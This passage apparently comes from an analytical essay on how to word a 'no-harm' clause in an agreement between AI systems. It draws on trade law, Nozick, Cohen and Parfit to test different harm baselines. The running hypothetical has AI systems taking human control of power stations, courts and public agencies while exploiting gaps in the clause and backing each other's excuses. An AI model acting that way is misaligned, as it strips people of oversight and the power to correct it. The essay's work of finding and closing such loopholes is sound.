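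A tighter tolerance slows the decline without stopping it. If the agreement allowed a yearly fall of 5% of what humans still held, the drop to 20 units would take about 22 years. A tolerance of zero would stop the decline, but every measurement error would look like a breach. The drafters could also let the baseline move only upwards, so that a judge always compared the humans' condition with the best on record. That would catch slow losses, but it would give the AI systems a reason to prevent even temporary gains, since each gain would permanently raise the standard.

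In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described an unplanned version of the periodic reset, which he called shifting baselines. Each generation of fisheries scientists judged changes against the stocks it had first known and mostly ignored earlier baselines, so nobody saw the whole decline. A later survey compared the best daily catches of fishers of different ages. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had, and few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

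Unlike Pauly's scientists, the parties to an agreement could keep the inventory from the day of signing. But the inventory would protect humans only if the judge had to consult it. Drafters who want the baseline to reset each year could therefore add a second test that caps the total loss since signing. This cap would be close to a floor, a minimum that must hold whatever would have happened otherwise.

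### A dated baseline in the EU–UK trade treaty

Trade law already uses a status quo baseline. During the Brexit negotiations, the European Union (EU) feared that the United Kingdom would weaken its labour and environmental rules to undercut European firms. Their Trade and Cooperation Agreement therefore contains non-regression clauses, which are promises not to lower protection below an existing level. In the Council of the EU's published text, Article 391 forbids each side to weaken its environmental protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties" below the levels in place when the transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Article 387 contains the same promise for labour standards.

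The drafters blocked some evasions. A party that keeps a law but stops enforcing it can be in breach. Environmental targets that were already law in 2020 belong to the baseline even if they fall due later, so a party can't cancel a promised improvement and claim that nothing has got worse. The baseline in an agreement among AI systems could likewise include a power that humans were due to regain five years after signing. Other evasions are still possible. The clause covers protection "provided overall", which presumably lets a party weaken one rule if it strengthens another. A party that has raised its standards since 2020 may also lower them again to the 2020 level, since it has promised only to "strive" for improvement.

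The clauses protect a fixed level of standards, so a party can comply while falling behind the other. According to City AM's *UK has ‘done little to diverge’ from Europe since Brexit*, analysts at the think tank UK in a Changing Europe found that Britain had barely reformed its EU-era rules on labour, products and the environment. The gap still widened because the EU adopted new rules and Britain didn't follow, which the analysts call passive divergence. Article 411 separately allows either side to take limited countermeasures if large differences in protection materially affect trade. Gluer (2025), in an analysis of the clauses, thinks this could apply even when the difference comes from one side raising its standards.

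Britain and the EU have since turned to a baseline that moves with EU law. *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations* (Peers, 2026) describes new treaties that bring back dynamic alignment, under which Britain matches changes in EU legislation and case law. This prevents passive divergence, but it lets the EU decide how the baseline changes.

Comparing protection with its level on a fixed date should not require a judge to consider causes, but the complaining side must show both that protection fell and that the fall affected trade or competition. That requires some view of what would have happened under the old rules. No panel has ruled on these clauses, and as of October 2025 neither side had invoked them, according to Gluer. The best guide is a case that the United States brought against Guatemala under a different trade agreement, which forbade the parties to neglect their labour laws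 "in a manner affecting trade".

The United States complained that Guatemala had not enforced court orders that protected workers. The panel asked whether this had given particular employers a competitive advantage. For shipping companies at the port of Quetzal, the United States had to show that exporters used the port, that these companies served them, that lax enforcement cut the companies' costs, and that they passed on enough of the saving to help the exporters compete. It had evidence for only the first three. The panel accepted that garment manufacturers had avoided back pay they owed to workers, but the United States couldn't show how much. The United States established an effect on trade at just one employer, where Guatemala's inaction had removed the risk that workers would organise.

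Gluer thinks the panel demanded too much and would let a judge infer an advantage from changed conditions of competition. Federico Ortino, a professor of international law, reads the EU–UK clauses even more broadly. In a report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, summarised in WiredGov's *“Serious risk” of EU-UK deal breach*, he argues that a potential effect on competition could be enough. One of his options for reform is to delete the condition. A dispute between the EU and South Korea over freedom of association provides some evidence that this would work. The relevant duty had no such condition, and the panel in that case did not require the EU to prove an effect on trade.

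The closest thing to a dispute under the EU–UK clauses concerned a 2023 British law that let employers in services such as health, fire and transport make some staff work during a strike. The EU raised the law at a joint committee that October, and Britain replied that it had no effect on trade or investment. Britain has since repealed it. Gluer doubts that a complaint would have succeeded, because public services seldom compete with European firms. Even if one had, the EU could have suspended its own obligations only in proportion to the trade effects, so Britain might have preferred to accept the penalty and keep the law.

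AI systems that negotiate mainly to protect themselves from one another might add a similar condition to a no-harm term, so that a party breaches it by reducing human control only if this affects the other parties. A system that seized human institutions to outgrow its rivals would then be in breach. But if all the systems took equal amounts of control from humans, none would gain an advantage, and a judge would find no breach however much humans had lost. Any compensation for a breach would also go to the rival systems it harmed, and humans might receive none.

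### Losses that no party caused

A status quo baseline with no condition about causes holds the parties responsible for everything that happens. In the example of the AI that runs a valley's irrigation, a judge who compares the drought year's harvest only with the previous year's will blame the AI for all 10 lost tonnes, although the water it diverted caused only 5 tonnes of the loss. In a wet year, the error favours the AI. If the harvest would have reached 110 tonnes and the diversion cut it to 102, the farmers have lost 8 tonnes even though the harvest is 2 tonnes above the baseline.

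One argument for holding the AI responsible for the drought is that it may be better able than the farmers to prepare for dry years. Another is that a rule that ignores causes gives the AI no room to dispute what caused a loss. The clause would work as insurance, but an insurer with enough power will want to control the risks it insures. An AI system that had to answer for every fall in human income would have a reason to stop people from striking, retiring early or electing a government with a risky economic policy. A related problem has appeared in experiments with much simpler artificial agents when a penalty compares their surroundings with the starting state.

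The EU–UK clauses mostly avoid this difficulty because they concern each party's own laws. When a drought lowers the rivers, neither side has weakened its environmental protection. An agreement among AI systems could likewise measure what each system does or holds, such as the number of decisions it takes without human approval. In the example, A and B each went from 20 units to 40, so a judge could assign 20 of the lost units to each without asking what B would have done if A had refrained. This approach works less well if people stop using the powers they have, because every system could then stay within its limits while humans lost control in practice.

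### Changes that humans choose

A clause may forbid something that the people it protects want. Suppose voters decide in a referendum to let an AI system run their hospitals because it saves more lives than human managers do. If the system accepts the job, human control falls below its level when the agreement was signed, so the system is in breach.

States that accept a baseline fixed at a past date face a milder version of this problem. John Fingleton, who led a review of the rules that slow down British nuclear projects, warned in September 2026 that officials might believe they were "locked into EU regulation circa 2022" (nuclear-news, *Don’t get ‘locked in’ by EU rules, top nuclear adviser warns Burnham*, 2026). He didn't identify the legal obligation he had in mind, but a government that wants to build reactors quickly can easily find an old level of environmental protection inconvenient.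 The EU may have the same difficulty. Akdogan (2026) argues that its recent retreat from environmental law breaches similar promises in its own trade agreements. The parties to a trade treaty can amend it, but if humans weren't parties to an agreement among AI systems, they could neither amend nor waive the baseline clause.

The drafters could make an exception for changes that humans consent to. That would permit the AI-run hospitals, but a system good at persuasion might get consent to almost anything. The judge would then have to decide whether people would have agreed without the persuasion, which is another counterfactual.

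A narrower exception seems safer. The clause could treat a power as still belonging to humans as long as they can take it back. The voters could then hand over their hospitals if they kept the right to dismiss the system. But they would also have to be able to use that right, and after twenty years without human managers, there might be nobody left who could run a hospital. It would also be hard to say in which year the voters had lost control.

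### A bad starting point

A baseline fixed at signing also gives special standing to whatever people and AI systems happened to hold that day. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised American judges for a similar assumption in his article "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). The title refers to *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 case about a state law that barred bakeries from employing people for more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts that the Supreme Court struck down the limit five to four, ruling that it violated liberty of contract.

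On Sunstein's reading, the judges of that period saw the existing distribution of wealth, and the common law behind it, as natural. They therefore thought the state was neutral when it left the distribution alone and needed a justification when it changed it. Sunstein replies in *The Partial Constitution* that the state had partly created the distribution through the law of property and contract, so leaving it alone was also a choice.

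David Bernstein disputes Sunstein's historical claims in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*. Sunstein conceded in *Reply* (2003) that his article "was not a work of legal history", although he found Bernstein's account incomplete. The beliefs of the judges of 1905 matter little for a no-harm term, because a distribution can result from earlier rules and wrongs whether or not any judge has ever overlooked this.

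In the example, A and B together held 40 units of control at signing. A baseline fixed at signing treats those units the same whether A and B bought them fairly or obtained them by fraud. If the agreement also forbids the parties to harm one another, it protects those units. A law that returned 10 units from A to humans would leave A worse off than at signing, and A could object to it much as a bakery owner objected to shorter hours.

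The baseline can preserve injustice among humans too. Suppose one man rules a country of fifty million people when the parties sign the agreement. An AI system that later helps the citizens hold elections would reduce his control, so it would harm him under a term that protects each person separately. The same term would count no harm to anyone if a system left the citizens as hungry as they were at signing.

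The drafters could choose an earlier date, from before the AI systems had acquired much. Each party would then argue for the date that suited it best, and a party that saw the agreement coming could worsen the humans' condition beforehand. An early date would also protect less of what people have gained since. If the drafters went back thirty years, the baseline would probably include more human control but worse medicine, and a party could take away every medical advance since then without leaving anyone worse off than the baseline. So the agreement might need an early date for control and a later one for welfare.

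## A world without AI as the baseline

With the no-AI baseline, drafters don't have to choose a date, because the comparison is between how people live today and how they would be living today if there were no AI. The baseline also doesn't count the effects of bad weather as harm by AI systems. In the drought year, the valley's farmers did better with the AI's irrigation than they would have without it, so by this baseline the AI did them no harm, even though it had also diverted some of their water.

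The no-AI baseline is strict if harm is measured by control and lenient if it is measured by welfare. In the example of A and B, humans would hold all 100 units of control in a world without AI, so A and B were already 40 units in breach on the day they signed. No AI system that wanted to keep any control could accept that. A and B could easily accept measuring harm by welfare, since people end up far better off than they would be without AI. An agreement with a no-AI baseline would therefore probably measure welfare, and A and B could then take the last 20 units of human control without breaching it.

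### What "without AI" could mean

Anyone who applies this baseline has to decide what to remove from history. If the drafters chose a world in which nobody ever built AI, they would have to define AI, because removing only the most capable systems changes a few years of history, while removing all machine learning changes decades.

The clause might instead set the baseline as a world where nobody deployed the particular AI systems that signed the agreement. Other companies might then have deployed similar ones, and people could be nearly as rich as they are now, with nearly as little say.

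A world without AI could also mean one where the systems exist but do nothing from some date onwards. Researchers have used inaction baselines like this with simple agents in small simulated worlds, where little depends on the agent. But if A already runs a country's power grid, the baseline includes the blackout that would follow if A stopped, so it has the same flaw as Immerman's.

These worlds would probably differ more every year. Suppose the welfare index stands at 100 at signing. It would grow by 1.8% a year without any AI, and by 8% a year if other companies' systems had replaced A and B. If A and B stopped working at signing, it would drop to 60 and then grow by 1.8% a year.

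| Years after signing | Nobody built AI | Nobody deployed A or B | A and B do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 108 | 61 |
| 10 | 120 | 216 | 72 |
| 30 | 171 | 1,006 | 102 |

If actual welfare reached 300 after ten years and stayed there for another twenty, a judge would find an enormous loss compared with the world in which other systems had replaced A and B, but no loss compared with either of the other worlds.

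Nobody can observe any of these three worlds. A country that banned AI would be a poor substitute, because it would still buy medicines that AI systems had designed and sell goods to economies that AI systems ran. In the early years, researchers could learn about a system's local effects by comparing towns that had adopted it with towns that hadn't, but they couldn't learn this way what the whole world would be like without it. Small disagreements about that world also grow with time. If the index started at 100 and rose by 1% a year, it would reach 270 after a century, and if it rose by 3%, it would reach 1,922. Even with perfect evidence about all three worlds, a judge wouldn't know which one the clause meant.

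A party that wants a low figure can make a serious case for one. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the alternative to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and other new technologies may make a global catastrophe more likely. He puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years without superintelligence. If it arrived and went well, he thinks it could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, therefore raises their life expectancy if:

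(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom is discussing when to launch superintelligence, but a party to a no-harm term could use the same argument.

The result depends heavily on how long people would live without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine would have given them 700 more years, the highest acceptable risk of death, x, would be 50%. Bostrom finds that a fall in death rates before launch can justify a longer wait, but he thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be for the worse. His formula also compares only average years of life. If superintelligence killed 97% of people and gave each of the others 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, which is more than the 40 they would have had without it.

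In the example of A and B, the no-AI welfare figure after ten years was 120. A could defend a figure of 40 by citing a war and a pandemic that it says AI systems prevented. The humans' representative could defend 130 by pointing to how fast welfare was rising before AI. Neither figure would change the verdict while actual welfare is 300, but who makes the estimate could greatly affect how much A may take next. If the judge accepts 40, welfare could fall to less than half its level at signing without a breach, while a figure of 130 would require A to leave people better off than they were at signing.

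### Nozick's proviso

Philosophers have argued about a similar baseline for fifty years, in a dispute over how anyone can come to own land. John Locke held that people may take things from nature if they leave "enough and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defends a weaker condition, which he calls the Lockean proviso.

1. Land and other natural resources start out belonging to nobody, and everyone is free to use them.
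2. Someone who takes a resource as property ends other people's freedom to use it. That alone doesn't wrong them, because it need not leave them worse off.
3. The taking is permissible if nobody ends up worse off than they would be if the resource had stayed open to all. Benefits can make up for losses.
4. A society with private property is so productive that almost everyone in it, including people who own nothing, is better off than they would be if resources had stayed open to all.
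5. So people may take nearly everything, and those who come too late to own anything have no complaint on that account.

In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986) illustrates the third premise with the example of a beach. Someone encloses the beach, charges a dollar a day for entry and picks up the litter every night. If every visitor would rather pay for the clean beach than use the dirty one for free, enclosing it meets the proviso.

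Nozick weakened Locke's condition because the stronger version seems to forbid all property. Suppose Z finds no land left to take. Then Y, who took the last piece, left Z worse off and shouldn't have taken it. But that means X, who took the piece before, left Y with nothing Y could permissibly take, so X was wrong too, and so on back to the first owner. Nozick avoids this by counting only the lost use of things and ignoring the lost chance to become an owner.

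The proviso still forbids some takings. Nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and the same limit applies to an owner whose water hole becomes the only one because the others dry up. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, since patients have no less than they would have had without him. Nozick admits that he hasn't properly worked out where the baseline should lie. But he thinks private property makes a society so much richer than the baseline that only a catastrophe could bring the proviso into play.

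### Cohen's reply

Cohen tests the proviso on two people, A and B (here called Anna and Ben to avoid confusion with the AI systems), who live off land that nobody owns. Anna gets m bushels of wheat from the land, and Ben gets n. Anna then takes all the land, or so much that Ben can't live off the rest, and offers him n + p bushels to work under her direction. He accepts because he would otherwise starve. Anna organises the work well and gets m + q, where q is greater than p. Ben has at least as much wheat as he would have if the land had stayed open, so the proviso permits what Anna did.

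Cohen sees no reason why that should be the only comparison. With m = n = 100, p = 10 and q = 50, some of the possibilities he considers look like this:

| What happens to the land | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| It stays open to both | 100 | 100 |
| Anna takes it (what actually happened) | 150 | 110 |
| Ben takes it and organises as well as Anna | 110 | 150 |
| Ben takes it and organises better than Anna | 160 | 170 |
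| Ben takes it and can't organise | 100 | 100 |

If Ben would have organised the work as well as Anna did, she has 40 bushels more than he does only because she acted first. Perhaps he held back out of consideration for her. If he would have organised it better, both are poorer than they need be, yet the proviso still protects Anna's claim. Ben might even design the new division of labour himself and still receive the same 110 bushels, while Anna contributes nothing except her ownership.

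Cohen thinks that if Ben can't organise anything, Anna's taking land is justified only if the two didn't already own it jointly. A joint owner of a house can't section off part of it without the other owner's agreement. If Anna and Ben owned the land in the same way, Ben could have refused permission until Anna offered him more than 110 bushels. Cohen complains that Nozick assumes anyone was free to take the land.

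Ben also now takes orders from Anna. Cohen finds it extraordinary that libertarians, who care so much about being in charge of one's own life, tend to leave this out. He then sets the point aside and counts only bushels, so that his case against the proviso doesn't depend on it. But he later returns to Ben's wishes, pointing out that Nozick would condemn a state that taxed Ben for health insurance he didn't want, even if Ben gained from it, while the proviso lets Anna take the land against Ben's will as long as he ends up no worse off.

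Cohen's student Michael Otsuka, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes, points out that the proviso would let one person take all the land and hire everybody else, if their wages left them no worse off. So a larger economy would not necessarily give Ben a choice of employers.

A better defence of Nozick is that Ben lost nothing he had a right to. He could use the land before, and Anna has fully compensated him for losing that use. To show that she owed him more, Cohen has to show that Ben already had some claim to the land, and Nozick notes that believers in collective property also have to explain how such claims arise. Joint ownership also has a drawback, as Cohen accepts. People can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, so if they need everyone's permission to use it, they don't really control their own lives.

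Cohen makes another concession that helps Nozick. He is willing to exclude a few silly alternatives, such as a society in which everybody is the slave of its tallest member. But he thinks almost certainly no economic system would pass a comparison with all the reasonable alternatives, because somebody would always have done better under one of them. He concludes that philosophers should stop testing economic systems this way. A no-harm term that compared the humans' condition with every reasonable alternative would have the same defect.

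The drafters need to name one baseline or a few. Nozick at least names one, but much depends on the choice. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* allows people to acquire almost everything, while *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, which words its proviso differently, concludes that nobody has ever acquired any natural resources.

### From land to AI systems

After ten years, the humans in the example of A and B are much like Ben. They are better off than they would be without AI, but they hold only 20 of the 100 units of control. If the clause covers only welfare, A and B can defend themselves as Nozick would defend Anna.

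The proviso applies only to things that nobody owns, which weakens the defence. The land, power stations and public offices that A and B might want mostly belong to people or their governments. Nozick doesn't let anyone take another person's property just because the owner ends up better off. Under a no-harm term with a no-AI welfare baseline, such a taking would not count as harm, so the term would protect humans less than Nozick's theory does.

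His argument applies more directly to things nobody owns yet, such as minerals on the Moon. It also allows A and B to buy what humans choose to sell, within limits. If the proviso forbids appropriating all the world's drinkable water, it also forbids buying all of it.

Humans could also dispute the AI systems' claim to have produced the gains. People built these systems and wrote much of what they learned from, so humans could compare themselves to Ben in the version of the example where he designs the division of labour but most of the benefit goes to Anna.

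The point Cohen set aside matters more here than it did for him. Anna can cut Ben's wage from 110 bushels to 100 at any time without violating the proviso, and A and B could let human welfare fall from 300 to 120 without breaching their agreement. Once A and B controlled the courts and the police, nobody could stop them from letting it fall below 120 either. Humans who gave up control in return for high welfare would therefore also give up their means of ensuring that it lasted.

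### Benefits that pay for later losses

If a no-harm term compares total welfare with and without AI, an early benefit can offset a later loss. Suppose welfare would be 120 without AI, and A develops a cancer treatment that raises it to 200. Five years later, A takes over the agency that sets food prices and raises them to pay for its own energy, which lowers welfare to 140. People are still better off than they would be without AI, so A has kept the agreement. The treatment continues to count in A's favor for as long as people use it.

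If control is counted in the same total as welfare, a cure can directly offset a loss of control. In the example of A and B, human welfare is 180 points higher than it would be without AI, and human control is 80 units lower. The total is a net benefit if the judge values a unit of control at less than 2.25 points of welfare. Testing control separately would prevent this, but the cure could still offset the harm from higher food prices, because both affect welfare.

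Nozick accepts that the benefits of a whole civilisation can make up for the freedoms it takes away. Charles Fourier, an early French socialist, held that civilisation had taken away people's freedom to gather food, pasture animals and hunt, and that society therefore owed them a guaranteed minimum. Nozick replies that society owes compensation only to people, if any, for whom the benefits didn't outweigh the lost freedoms. An AI system could give the same answer to people who wanted to govern themselves again.

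But Nozick's remarks on patents suggest a limit. He says that an inventor's patent doesn't deprive others of something they would have had anyway, at least at first. Somebody else would probably have made the discovery eventually, so he suggests that patents should last roughly as long as that would have taken. By the same reasoning, if human researchers would have found the cancer treatment twelve years after A did, A should get credit for twelve years. After that, the treatment would become part of the baseline, which would rise from 120 to 200, and people at 140 would have lost 60 points.

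The twelve-year figure would be a guess, and the evidence for it would get worse over time because, as Nozick points out, people seldom try to reinvent something they already know about. Human laboratories might have closed because A's treatment worked so well.

A stricter rule would credit a benefit only against harm that was necessary to provide it. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Derek Parfit describes a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a facial scar. The scar is a harm, but Parfit thinks the surgeon deserves no blame, because the surgeon knows that the operation won't be worse for the patient and can't ask first. That operation wouldn't justify scarring the patient again a year later. A didn't need to control food prices to treat cancer, and it could have asked people first. Parfit also says that the surgeon must not infringe the patient's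 autonomy, and an AI system that takes control from people against their will can hardly meet that condition.

### People who would not have existed

This baseline has a further problem if the parties intend the agreement to last indefinitely. Who is born depends on exactly when people conceive children, and many ordinary events change that. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. Such effects spread "like ripples in a pool", and he asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. AI systems that changed where people worked and whom they met would also change who is born.

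Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. In one of Parfit's examples, a community chooses a risky energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. Under a safer policy, different people would have been born instead of the victims. The victims' lives were worth living on the whole, so the choice wasn't worse for them or for anyone else.

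A no-harm term that protects each person separately and uses a no-AI baseline would eventually protect almost nobody. Everyone born before AI could affect who was born would be dead within about 120 years. After that, nobody alive would have existed in a world without AI, so no judge could find that anyone was worse off than in that world, except possibly people whose lives were so bad that it would have been better for them never to exist.

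This would excuse even direct attacks. Parfit contrasts the energy policy with a lazy technician who doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. Checking the tank wouldn't have changed who was born, so the technician clearly made the victims worse off. But if A were the technician, a judge using this baseline would compare the leak with a world in which A never existed, and the victims wouldn't have been born in that world. For the same reason, A would not count as harming any of a city's inhabitants if it poisoned them in 2200.

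Some philosophers, such as David Boonin, accept that choices like the risky energy policy are not wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Many others find this very hard to believe.

Parfit is inclined to think it makes no moral difference whether a choice is worse for particular people. He imagines two medical programmes that would each prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. One treats women who are already pregnant, so the same children are born without the disability. The other advises women to delay conception, so different children are born without it. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. He suggests that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than other people who might have lived.

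A no-harm term could follow Parfit by comparing the people of 2200 with the people who would have been alive then without AI. But Parfit limits his principle to cases in which the same number of people would exist either way, and a world without AI would almost certainly have a different number. If the term compared total welfare, AI systems could offset low welfare with a larger population, since 60 billion people at a welfare level of 20 have a higher total than 10 billion at 100. If it compared average welfare, AI systems could raise the average by discouraging poor people from having children.

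The drafters could instead protect a group that continues while its members change, such as the people of the valley or humanity as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal, in which "the child produced by the couple" can refer to different children depending on what the couple does, and the child it refers to may fare worse after one choice than after another. "The people of the valley in 2200" can work the same way. Critics ask how this explains what is wrong with the choice when no actual person has lost anything by it.

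Parties to an agreement can avoid that question, because they can promise to protect whoever lives in the valley. Parfit notes that his conclusions don't apply to obligations that arise from promises. However, if humans are not parties, A has made its promise to B, and B may be willing to release A from it. A group can also prosper while many of its members suffer, so the agreement would still have to protect individuals, which would require a different baseline.

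Rights offer another solution, because a judge can find that someone violated a right without asking whether the victim is worse off. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to James Woodward, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a plane ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal saved Smith's life but violated his right against racial discrimination. The people of 2200 might likewise have a right to a say in how AI systems govern them, even if they owe their existence to those systems.

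Parfit objects that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right. That is plausible for a right not to be born into bad conditions, since nobody could have respected it without preventing the person's birth. It is much less plausible for a right to vote, because A could let the people of 2200 vote without changing who had been born.

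## What would most plausibly have happened otherwise

A judge who wants to know what one AI system did to humans doesn't have to imagine a world without AI. She can change only that system's conduct and work out what would have followed. This is the plausible-alternative baseline. If C stands for human control, then:

loss caused by A = max{0, C(A refrains and everyone else responds as expected) − C(what actually happened)}

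Drafters have good reason to favor this baseline because it isolates what A changed. The AI that runs the valley's irrigation would be responsible for the water it diverted but not for the weather. Courts use much the same test in ordinary accident cases when they ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This baseline is also likely to have better evidence behind it than a world without AI, since an engineer can estimate how much water a river would have carried without one canal.

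The problem is the assumption that "everyone else responds as expected". In the example of systems A and B, B would have expanded further if A had refrained, leaving humans with 15 units of control instead of 20. Likewise, A would have expanded further if B had refrained. On this baseline, neither system caused any loss, even though human control fell from 60 units to 20.

The excuse is also hard to check. To test A's claim, a judge needs to know what B would have done, and B is the best witness. But B's own defence depends on a matching claim about A, so each has a reason to confirm the other's claim.

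### "If I don't, someone else will"

Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish edition *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003) describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he refuses. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover remarks that if this argument justifies taking the job, it is hard to think of a wrong it wouldn't justify, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer. Still, he thinks the argument is very difficult for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to answer.

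Glover separates the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by moral doubts, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but together they have still taken all the food. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If a hundred AI systems each took 0.4 units of control, and no instrument could detect a change smaller than 1 unit, each system would still be responsible for 0.4 units under this principle.

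The principle doesn't help with the scientist, because his refusal wouldn't reduce the amount of weapons research. It also doesn't help with A, because A's restraint would have left humans with less.

Glover's main answer to the scientist is that his calculation leaves out side effects. If the scientist refuses the weapons job, he could look for more useful work, while a rival candidate who missed out on it might not. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly change what other scientists think of such research, and he can campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. Some side effects reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. For example, a small political party that loses votes looks less likely to win, so it loses more votes. An AI system's restraint might have similar effects. It could reduce the pressure on other systems to keep up, or show humans that restraint is possible.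 A defence based only on B's next move leaves out these side effects.

But Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. The scientist may be obscure, with a large family to feed and no other job in sight. So a judge couldn't reject the excuse on principle and would have to examine the facts of each case.

Another answer is to refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that a lie may even come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover is sceptical of it because other people may suffer when someone refuses to do wrong. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will release the rest. A no-harm term based on the Solzhenitsyn principle would require A to refrain even if B was certain to expand,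 and humans would then have 15 units instead of 20.

### The drone and the refugee camp

The excuse that the harm would have happened anyway looks much worse when one party acts just before another would have. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb one of two camps that are close together. One camp holds civilian refugees and the other holds rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all, but the drone can't tell which is which. It considers only the refugees' prospects. If it hits the rebels, the refugees will live, and if it hits the refugees, they would have died anyway. It therefore drops the bomb, which hits the refugees.

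On the counterfactual comparative account, the drone did not harm them, because they would have been dead either way. Most people would say it did. Beckers and colleagues work through the equations for a similar case, in which Batman has a fatal heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body, and the same method applies to the drone:

- The bomb kills the refugees if the drone bombs their camp.
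- The rebels kill the refugees if they attack and the bomb has not already killed them.
- The refugees die if either the bomb or the rebels kill them.

Under the causal definition of harm, the bombing caused the refugees' deaths even though the rebels would have killed them otherwise. The definition allows a judge to remove the bombing while holding some facts as they actually were, including that the rebels killed nobody. With that fact fixed, the refugees live. If the default utility is that of being alive, the bombing therefore harmed them. It also strictly harmed them, since they would have been no worse off without it.

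The same reasoning defeats the excuse that the loss would have happened anyway in simple cases of seizure. Suppose A takes over a power station an hour before B would have done so. B did not actually take the station, so the judge can hold that fact fixed when considering what would have happened if A had left it alone. In that case, humans would still have the station.

The verdict of harm requires a model that distinguishes death by bombing from death by rebel attack. Under a model that recorded only whether the drone bombed and whether the refugees died, the bombing would not count as harm. Likewise, if the only record is that humans lost the power station, A can argue that they would have lost it anyway, so the agreement would need a log of which system took what.

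A party can still escape the stricter version of the definition if its rival would have done slightly more damage. If the rebels would have tortured the refugees before killing them, the drone harmed them but did not strictly harm them. A's expansion is also harm but not strict harm. So a no-harm term that forbade only strict harm would again let a party excuse the damage it did by claiming that its rival would have done worse.

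### Harm that parties do together

In the drone case only one party killed anyone, whereas A and B both expanded. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) suggests a way to hold both responsible. In Parfit's example, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did, so Parfit accepts that neither harmed the victim. But he argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Those who together harm the victim are the smallest group such that he would have escaped harm if they had all acted differently. The group must be the smallest because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, even though Astaire was a bystander who played no part in the death.

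In the example, humans would have had 15 units if only A or only B had refrained, and 60 if both had. The smallest group whose restraint would have helped is A and B together.

Parfit also describes a case in which the excuse is sound. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly. Y would have left the man alone if X had not poisoned him, so the smallest group responsible for his death is X alone. This conflicts with the causal definition, under which Y harmed the man if the default is that he lives. The disagreement is over whether shortening a doomed life by a few minutes is a justified harm or no harm.

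A will want the baseline to be Y. It will say that it expanded only because B was about to, and that humans have 5 more units as a result. To accept this, a judge would have to believe that A would have refrained if B had. B will say the same about A. But if both would have refrained when the other did, and each could see what the other was doing, then B would have refrained once it saw A refrain, so A's claim that B would have expanded anyway is false. Both excuses can be true only if the systems moved at the same time, each wrongly expecting the other to expand. That gives humans a good reason to demand that the parties announce their plans and act in stages.

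Philosophers have tried to turn Parfit's suggestion into a general definition. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, examine the best-known attempt, by Neil Feit. They begin with a simple version, on which several events together harm a person if and only if:

1. the person would have been better off if none of the events had occurred, and
2. no smaller selection of those events meets the first condition.

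This gives the right answer for A and B. Humans would have had 60 units without either expansion, and removing just one of the two would have made them worse off.

Feit prefers a broader definition because of a case with three shooters, in which any two shots would kill but one would not even injure. On the simple version, each pair of shots harms the victim, but the three shots together do not. Feit therefore also counts any combination of harmful sets as harmful. Carlson and colleagues reply that this leads to contradictions. A man with a headache takes two painkillers when one would have been enough, and the second gives him heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one, whichever it was, so each pill harmed him. On Feit's definition, the two pills together also harmed him. But without either pill he would still have a terrible headache, so the two together benefited him as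 well, and nothing can both harm and benefit the same person overall.

The case of A and B is the reverse of the painkiller case. Each expansion alone left humans 5 units better off, but the two together left them 40 units worse off. If benefit mirrors harm, as Feit accepts, his definition implies that A and B together both harmed and benefited humans overall. A party's lawyers would certainly cite the finding of benefit. The drafters should use the simple version, which finds only harm here.

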